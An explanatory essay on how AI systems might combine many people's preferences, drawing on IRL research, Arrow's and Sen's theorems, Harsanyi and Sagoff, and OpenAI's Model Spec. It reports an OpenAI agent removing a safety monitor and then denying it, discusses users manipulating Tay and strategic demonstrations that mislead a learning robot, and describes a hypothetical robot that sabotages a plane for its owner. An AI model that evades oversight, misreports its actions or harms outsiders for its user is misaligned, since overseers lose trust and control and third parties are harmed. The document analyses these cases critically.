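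Anna and Ben could both sensibly agree to this in advance, since each expects the other to be wrong. Such an agreement would be useful if two rival companies would otherwise build separate machines. But the person who forecasts badly loses influence over everything, including drinks, which have nothing to do with the weather. Among the general public, the rule would favour people with a good education and access to reliable news. A machine can avoid this by using its own probabilities and taking only the utilities from people. But it will then sometimes refuse plans that everyone wants, so the people whose beliefs it ignores may not agree to build it.

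### Learning from many people at once

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that people want roughly the same thing, which avoids having to choose how much weight to give each person's preferences. Each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, whose weights are those of a shared underlying reward plus random variation. Each teacher acts optimally for their own reward. The learner observes one sequence of actions from each teacher and gives them all to an IRL algorithm.

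If the algorithm matches feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy IRL do, its policy earns about as much of the shared reward as choosing a teacher at random before each trip and copying that teacher throughout. Noothigattu and colleagues prove how many teachers are enough to keep the difference below a given size. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, about 398,000 teachers are enough to keep it below 1, where the largest possible total reward is about 39. This guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer teachers may be enough in practice.

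Copying a random teacher can do worse than acting on the shared reward, because every teacher's reward differs from it. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when this variation is small, so is the average loss. In the worst case, though, no algorithm can do better than copying a random teacher. They construct a problem with three possible policies, where one is best by the shared reward but a third of the teachers follow each. A different shared reward, under which another policy is best, produces the same three-way split, so even infinitely many teachers couldn't show which reward was the true one.

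They justify the assumption of like-mindedness with an analogy that the philosopher John Rawls drew between morality and grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but make slips when they are tired or distracted, and people may share moral rules in a similar way. The analogy is plausible for rules such as not hitting pedestrians, but it doesn't fit Anna and Ben, who have different tastes in drinks rather than a shared taste that they express imperfectly. A robot that treats their disagreement as noise may still reach a reasonable compromise, such as choosing one of them at random each morning, but its model of what they want is wrong.

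Noothigattu and colleagues mention an earlier system, from 2018, that decides ethical dilemmas using answers from 1.3 million people. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. Visitors made about 18 million comparisons, or 14 per person. The system fits a model to each person's answers and averages the models. For a new dilemma, it predicts how the population would vote and chooses the winner.

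Voting doesn't need a common scale, but averaging the models reintroduces one. The system assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so the most consistent people have the most influence on the average, as Ben did over the teapot. Replacing the million voters with a single average also removes Arrow's cycles, because the average gives each option one score, but the system then no longer represents who disagreed with whom.

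### What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

Chatbot developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward. We can calculate what happens when people actually want different things.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 3 units, and the other 40% prefer answer B by 10. Suppose also, in the pooled model's favour, that the units are comparable between people and λ is 1 for everyone. In a group of 100 people, choosing A is worth 60 × 3 = 180 units and choosing B is worth 40 × 10 = 400. But people with a preference of 3 units already choose their preferred answer 95% of the time, so a preference of 10 units can add only the remaining 5%. About 57% of all the comparisons therefore favour A, and the reward model gives A the higher score. If the minority preferred B by only 3 units instead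 of 10, the figure would be 59%, just two percentage points higher.

The strength of a preference therefore counts only when people hesitate. Echenique and colleagues' method would use response times to recover some of the missing information.

Which of two answers scores higher can also depend on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose 55% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses consistently. If the developer collects comparisons of A and B only, A gets the higher score. If the developer also collects the same number of comparisons between A and C and between B and C, B wins every comparison with C, while A wins only 55% of its comparisons with C. The best-fitting model then scores B above A and predicts that people will choose B over A 63% of the time, although only 45% do.

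A pooled reward model thus violates Arrow's independence condition. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since any method has to violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. Ranking B first is a reasonable compromise here, because nobody puts it last. But the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and a developer may have chosen those frequencies for reasons unrelated to fairness.

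### How people choose for others

Designers could also ask what people themselves consider a good compromise. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked 173 people in the United States to choose a drink for two hotel guests. The participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. One of the 20 choices had these numbers:

| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Who would choose it |
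|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Someone who wants the guests to be equally happy |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | Someone who helps the worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | Someone who maximises the total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | Someone who makes one guest as happy as possible |

Most of the other choices were less clear-cut because the same drink was often best by several standards, so the researchers used maximum entropy IRL to infer how much weight participants gave to each standard. A single model fitted to all the choices in a condition put all the weight on helping the worse-off guest, whether the manager choosing the drink was a person or a robot, and whether the guests were friends or strangers.

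The exception was a condition in which participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. The inferred weights there were 0.52 on the worse-off guest and 0.48 on the total. Harsanyi had argued that a rational person in this position would maximise the total, while Rawls had argued for helping whoever was worst off. Results from the 33 participants in this condition don't settle the argument. When the researchers instead inferred weights for each participant separately and averaged them, the happiest guest received more weight than the total.

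In later experiments, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. They tried to help whichever guest would be worse off over the whole series, rather than judging each drink separately. A robot that made coffee for Anna one day and tea for Ben the next would be doing something similar.

Favouring the worse-off guest doesn't by itself contradict Harsanyi's theorem. The numbers in the table measure enjoyment, which needn't be the same as utility. If the utility of x units of enjoyment were −1/x, drink 2 would have the highest total utility, at −0.325. Someone who maximised total utility could make the same choice if they thought extra enjoyment mattered much more to people who had little of it.

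The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers supplied the common scale. The stakes were also very low. People who protect the worse-off guest when serving drinks might not do so if it meant much longer commutes for 10,000 others.

### A formula or an argument

Russell told Gardels that a machine that maximised the sum of all humanity's utilities would already respect a plurality of values, rather than impose one culture's values on another. If an action affected only people in China, the machine would consider only what they wanted, including any communitarian values they held, and it would likewise take account of Americans' individualism if an action affected only them. When an action affects both groups, he said, somebody has to make the trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God.

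Adding up everyone's preferences is a good reply to the charge that machines would make everyone live in the same way, because people don't have to agree about what makes a life good. But adding is itself one way of making trade-offs between people, and many people's values include views about how those trade-offs should be made. Someone who believes that the worst-off should come first, or that nobody should have to lose sleep for other people's convenience, may reject the sum even if their own preferences get full weight.

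Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed assistance games with Russell, is more cautious. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he worried that choosing a method of aggregation is an indirect way of imposing one's own morals on others. Human societies developed their methods of combining preferences through coordination and argument, without any single person deciding on them, and he doesn't think we understand that process well. If he had to tell a very powerful system how to do it, he would specify as little as possible, having it devote equal effort to each individual and let the resulting "parliament" decide how to combine their values. Artificial agents might argue on people's behalf, as in a futuristic court.

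People who debate a decision can achieve some things that a fixed formula can't. The residents' representatives could explain why losing sleep is worse than the commuters think, and some commuters might change their minds. The two sides might also discover that closing the road at night would solve most of the problem. If they later regretted their decision, they could reconsider it. This matters to Hadfield-Menell because he wants AI systems to take part in a society's continuing disagreements about what is acceptable, rather than permanently fix today's answers.

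The parliament would still need a way to decide when argument didn't produce agreement. If it voted on rankings, Arrow's theorem would apply. If its decisions were consistent under risk and never went against a unanimous preference, they would amount to a weighted sum of people's preferences, even if no one intended this. Even the starting rule is an ethical choice, because giving each person's representative equal effort would give the commuters' side twenty times as much as the residents'.

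## How one person's wishes and the public interest could be reconciled

Most machines will belong to one person or company, or take instructions from one person at a time, but their actions will also affect other people.

A person's private interest is whatever makes that person's life go better. The public interest is harder to define. Utilitarians treat it as a weighted sum of everyone's private interests. Others include goods that people can only have together, such as clean air or honest courts, and doubt that a sum of individual gains captures their importance. On either view, the public interest covers everyone a decision affects, including people who have no say in it.

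A machine can run into three conflicts between the two:

- The person it serves may gain at the expense of outsiders. Anna's robot could get her a table at a full restaurant by cancelling a stranger's booking.
- The user and the designer may want different things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Microsoft wanted it to talk like a normal person, but a group of users wanted offensive entertainment and had taught it to make racist remarks within 24 hours.
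- Each person may gain from something that leaves everyone worse off. If every household's robot waters the lawn during a drought, the reservoir runs dry for all of them.

### Loyal and impartial machines

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, which in one version is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, Robbie solves her problem by arranging a computer malfunction that will delay the secretary-general's plane, even though this harms everyone on board.

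In another version, Robbie gives everyone's interests equal weight. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner, Robbie replies that people abroad need its help more urgently and leaves her to cook for herself. This may be admirable, but Russell points out that few people would buy such a robot, and it can't help anyone abroad if nobody buys it.

If Robbie compromises by counting Harriet's interests more heavily than other people's, no single weight gives sensible answers in both cases. Suppose, on some common scale, that dinner is worth 1 to Harriet and Robbie's help abroad is worth 1,000. Robbie will cook dinner only if Harriet's interests count more than 1,000 times as much as a stranger's. Now suppose that keeping both appointments is worth 5 to her, and the delay harms each of 300 passengers by 2, or 600 in total. Robbie will leave the plane alone only if her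 interests count less than 120 times as much, so any weight that makes Robbie cook dinner also makes it delay the plane.

Human assistants avoid this trouble by serving their employers within limits on what they may do to others, and a machine could follow the same pattern. A cook may make an employer's dinner while strangers go hungry, but may not sabotage a plane for the employer's benefit. Most people think it is worse to harm strangers than to fail to help them, although philosophers disagree about whether the distinction can be justified.

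But limits on harming others don't deal with the drought. Suppose 1,000 households each gain 1 unit of benefit from watering their lawn, and the water used on each lawn leaves every household 0.005 units worse off. A loyal robot compares its owner's gain of 1 with the owner's loss of 0.005 and turns on the sprinkler. When all the robots do this, each household gains 1 and loses 5. Every owner is then 4 units worse off than if nobody had watered, even though each robot served its owner correctly and none noticeably harmed anyone.

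### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society and takes everyone affected into account. In one of their examples, Ted wants his program for screening job applicants to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program picks up the same bias from names and addresses, so direct alignment fails because Ted doesn't get what he wanted. In another, Mark's recommendation system keeps people on his social network but makes them more politically polarised. Mark finds out and changes nothing, which makes his system directly aligned but socially misaligned.

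IRL is a method for direct alignment, at least when the machine learns from one person and serves that person. It might have helped Ted, but a more accurate estimate of what Mark wants would not help the people whose politics his system is changing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a machine acting for several people should satisfy their combined preferences. Those preferences needn't include any concern for anyone else, so a machine that satisfies them may still ignore outsiders' interests.

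Economists call an effect on other people an externality if those people haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit want a system's choices to take account of the harm it does to others. They don't want to eliminate all externalities, since a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs.

Arrow's theorem makes it hard to say what "society" wants overall, so one proposal is to use a partial ranking that includes only comparisons on which people generally agree, for example that saving lives is better than not saving them. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against this ranking. Where people disagree, the ranking doesn't constrain the system. It also allows some kinds of harm, since most societies let companies take customers from each other.

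*Aligned with Whom?* proposes several remedies for harm to third parties:

- Impact assessments, like the environmental ones that governments require before building a motorway or an airport. Operators may not know what harm their systems do, and may have little reason to find out.
- Informal norms among developers, and pressure from customers, employees and shareholders. These influence individuals more than they influence corporations.
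- Laws that ban some uses, set minimum standards for others or let injured people sue.
- Taxes on activities that are worth having in smaller amounts, such as tracking people's movements. Governments can pass the revenue on to those harmed.
- Rules that apply directly to AI systems, as well as to the people who operate them.

Taxes can make a loyal machine act like an impartial one without changing its objective. In the drought, watering one lawn does a total harm of about 5 to the other 999 households. If the council charges that amount for watering, a loyal robot compares a gain of 1 with a charge of 5 and leaves the lawn dry. This works only if the council knows how much harm watering does and the robot doesn't find a way to avoid the charge.

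Rules for the systems themselves are useful when the operator is unscrupulous or makes mistakes. They can also be easier to enforce. Regulators struggled to establish whether individual loan officers were biased, but they can test a lending algorithm.

### Preferences about other people

A machine that follows a kind owner's wishes would do some good for others, because it would learn the owner's concern for them. People show this concern in their behaviour, as the players did when they gave onions to another cook. But if each person's utility already includes concern for others, adding up everyone's utilities produces odd results.

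Suppose Alice's utility is her own well-being plus half of Bob's, and Bob's utility is just his own well-being:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + ½ w(Bob)

U(Bob) = w(Bob)

The total is w(Alice) + 1.5 w(Bob), so Bob's well-being counts one and a half times as much as Alice's. If a slice of cake would add 10 to Alice's well-being or 8 to Bob's, a machine that maximises the total gives it to Bob, because 1.5 × 8 = 12. Alice loses the cake because she cares about Bob and he doesn't care about her, even though she would benefit more from it and would rather have it herself (10 against 4).

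By the same arithmetic, popular people count for more. Someone with ten friends like Alice counts six times as much as someone with no friends. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to utilitarianism in the 1970s partly for this reason. He argued that counting people's "external" preferences, which are about what others should get, undermines the idea that everyone counts equally.

A machine could avoid this by adding up each person's well-being and ignoring the half-weight Alice gives to Bob's. But some of her concern for Bob is part of her own well-being. If Bob is her son and falls ill, she suffers too, and the machine ought to count that. It should leave out only her wish that he do well regardless of how it affects her. Alice's behaviour may not distinguish the two, since she would give him cake either way. Even the half-weight depends on how the machine compares a unit of Bob's well-being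 with a unit of hers.

Leaving out malice seems more urgent. If 1,000 people each gain 0.2 units of utility from watching someone suffer, and the victim loses 100, the suffering raises total utility by 100. Harsanyi therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his version of utilitarianism. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

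Excluding envy turns out to be much harder than excluding sadism. Russell shows in *Human Compatible* that envy and pride have the same effect on a person's utility as malice. Suppose Alice cares about Bob to degree C, minds being worse off than him to degree E and enjoys being better off than him to degree P. Her utility is

w(Alice) + C w(Bob) − E [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] + P [w(Alice) − w(Bob)],

which simplifies to

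(1 + E + P) w(Alice) + (C − E − P) w(Bob).

With C = 0.5, E = 0.4 and P = 0.3, the expression becomes 1.7 w(Alice) − 0.2 w(Bob). Alice is fond of Bob but competitive, yet she acts exactly like someone who has no competitive feelings and wishes him slightly ill. A machine that observes only her choices can't separate her affection from her envy, so it can't exclude one and keep the other.

A machine could treat any negative concern for others as zero. This would stop it from helping anyone do harm out of spite, but it would also disregard a lot of what people strive for, such as winning a race or having the best garden in the street, because wanting these things includes wanting other people not to have them.

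### When everyone agrees to overrule someone

Preferences about other people also cause trouble for personal liberty. In 1970 Sen described two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier to see Prude made to read it. We can give their preferences numbers:

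| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prude reads it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each of them has the final say over their own reading. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather nobody read it than be the one to read it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". So "Lewd reads" ranks above "Prude reads", even though both prefer "Prude reads".

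Sen proved that if a rule has to work for every possible set of preferences, it can't both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each.

A machine that maximises the total would make Prude read the book. If it ignored what each of them wants the other to read, it would compare Prude's loss of 1 from reading with Lewd's gain of 2 and give the book to Lewd. Each would then control their own reading, but both would prefer that Prude read the book.

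They could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd gives it up. Several philosophers have replied to Sen that such a deal violates nobody's liberty, because both accept it freely. This suggests that a machine should propose the deal and let them decide. The machine might then have to enforce the deal, since Prude would prefer not to read the book once Lewd can no longer read it.

### Consumers and citizens

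Harsanyi distinguished between people's personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences guide most of what a person does, and usually favour that person's own interests and those of family and friends. Moral preferences are those a person has when being impartial, as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Harsanyi thought people might take this impartial attitude only rarely, so a machine that watched someone's everyday conduct would learn little about their moral preferences.

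On Harsanyi's view, it isn't a serious problem if everyday behaviour reveals people's personal preferences but not their moral ones. An impartial person wants everyone's personal preferences to be satisfied as far as possible, so behaviour is the right evidence for which preferences to combine, and moral preferences matter only for deciding how to combine them.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejected this division of labour in the 1980s. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to visit it in its natural state, and many more said they would go there to ski. But almost all of them said the government should not have let Disney build the resort. Sagoff also wrote that he bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to ban the bottles, and that he loved his car and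 hated the bus but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

He concluded that people act in two roles. As consumers they pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens they judge what their community should do. He thought that others can dispute such a judgement with reasons, so it would be a mistake to add it up with people's tastes.

An economist could answer that one set of preferences explains all of this. As with the lawns in the drought, one person who stops buying disposable bottles bears all the inconvenience and removes hardly any litter. A ban removes nearly all of it, so a person can consistently buy the bottles and vote for the ban. The students may rank "no resort" first, "a resort where I ski" second and "a resort where I don't ski" last. Once the resort exists, their trips reveal only how they rank the last two.

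This is a good answer to the claim that people have two separate sets of preferences, but a robot that inferred from ski trips that the students were glad to have the resort would still be wrong. It would have misidentified the options they were choosing between, and watching more ski trips wouldn't correct that mistake.

Votes and opinions are also imperfect evidence of what people value. One vote almost never decides an election, so people can vote for a petrol tax to feel public-spirited, with little chance that their vote will make them pay it. Private conduct is good evidence for private matters, such as what to cook for Anna, but she could reasonably object if her robot treated her driving to work as a vote against buses.

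### People who know that a machine is learning from them

People who realise that their behaviour influences a shared machine may act differently to get their way. In an ordinary assistance game, the human has no reason to mislead the robot because both receive the same reward. Fickinger and colleagues, including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, extended the game to several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own.

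Suppose Anna would like coffee on 60% of mornings and Ben on 20%. Their robot watches them choose for a month, then makes coffee as often as they chose it on average. If both are honest, it makes coffee 40% of the time. But if Anna pretends to want coffee every morning, the average rises to 60%, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by never choosing coffee, which brings the average down to 50%. Neither can then do better by changing, and the robot wrongly infers that Anna always wants coffee and Ben never does.

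Fickinger and colleagues show that the same trick works against maximum entropy IRL and other feature-matching methods when these methods pool several people's demonstrations. A strategic person multiplies the result they want by the number of people and subtracts what everyone else has demonstrated. For Anna, this is 2 × 60 − 20 = 100. The researchers also wrote an algorithm that efficiently finds the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation can't be relied on to prevent cheating.

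A better learning method won't remove the problem entirely. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that only two kinds of decision procedure, and lotteries between them, always give people a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose. For example, the robot could pick Anna or Ben at random each month and copy that person's demonstration. Neither would then have a reason to exaggerate, but the robot would never find a compromise.

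Fickinger and colleagues propose a solution in which the machine learns from behaviour that matters to people for its own sake. They call such arrangements "collegial". Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each choose one drink, and the robot makes the most popular one from then on, breaking ties at random. Coffee is worth 0.5 to Anna, tea 0.4 and cocoa 0.1. Ben chooses tea and Carla chooses cocoa.

| Anna's choice | Value of the robot's later drinks | Value if she must also drink her choice now |
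|---|---|---|
| Coffee (honest) | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Tea (strategic) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If Anna is only casting a vote, she does better by choosing tea, which wins outright. But if she also has to drink what she chooses, and that drink matters as much to her as the later ones, she does better by choosing honestly. The researchers calculate that in a vote like this one, a third of all possible preferences give a person a reason to be dishonest when the choice has no direct consequences, but only a ninth do when those consequences matter as much as the robot's decision.

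They also prove that honesty is always best if the direct consequences matter enough. The threshold depends on how close a person's best options are in value. If someone likes coffee and tea almost equally, they lose almost nothing by pretending to prefer the one they like less, so the direct consequences would have to matter enormously for honesty to be best.

This result is awkward when combined with Sagoff's argument. People have the least reason to fake their everyday conduct, because they have to live with it, but that conduct mostly shows what they want as consumers. Their opinions about public questions are better evidence of what they want as citizens, but people lose nothing by exaggerating them. They lose nothing by exaggerating their ratings of chatbots either, so an organised group could shift a chatbot's views as easily as the pranksters shifted Tay's.

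### Where OpenAI draws the line

AI companies have to settle these conflicts, and several now publish their answers in model specifications. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. A model should serve what people value, and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

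OpenAI also wants to prevent models from taking this too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should leave the decision to them and not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made.

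OpenAI handles conflicts between user and designer through a fixed order of priority called the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

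A household robot that followed these rules would be loyal to Harriet, within limits. It would stay and cook her dinner. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects the impartial alternative, stating that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The robot would also leave the plane alone, because minimising harm includes thinking about the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The model should avoid harming outsiders such as the passengers and should consider their circumstances, but they have no place in the chain of command and can't instruct it.

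The position of the line can change. Mowshowitz found that the October revision left the absolute prohibitions and the chain of command essentially unchanged, but moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which only OpenAI can change, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference because of what users could already do.

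Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Who sets the limits?

For now, AI companies choose the fixed limits on what users can have a model do. OpenAI defends its approach as modest. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to have few fixed limits, but it doesn't show that the company should choose them, because deciding which harms users may never cause to strangers is also a moral judgement.

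A company also has a private interest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. These aims often coincide, since a chatbot that helped someone sabotage a plane would also damage the company's reputation. They are more likely to conflict when the harm is spread thinly across many people or is hard to trace, as with Mark's recommendation system.

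OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec, but OpenAI decides what to do with the replies. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, and offer some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking suggests a fairer basis for the fixed limits. If they covered only what nearly everyone agrees on, a company enforcing them would not be imposing its own morality. This works well for prohibiting the sabotage of planes, but less well for privacy or political persuasion, where agreement shrinks as the group grows from a club to a country to the whole world. *Aligned with Whom?* assigns these disputes to governance, meaning that public institutions should settle them and impose the answers on both operators and AI systems.

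Companies can already have their models follow some public decisions by telling them to obey the law, and the highest level of OpenAI's Spec now includes violations of applicable laws among the harms it emphasises. But legislators wrote most existing laws with human abilities in mind. When following someone took a team of people, governments kept surveillance for a few important suspects, so a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI has made mass surveillance cheap, so a machine that obeys the old laws could do things that legislators previously had no need to forbid.
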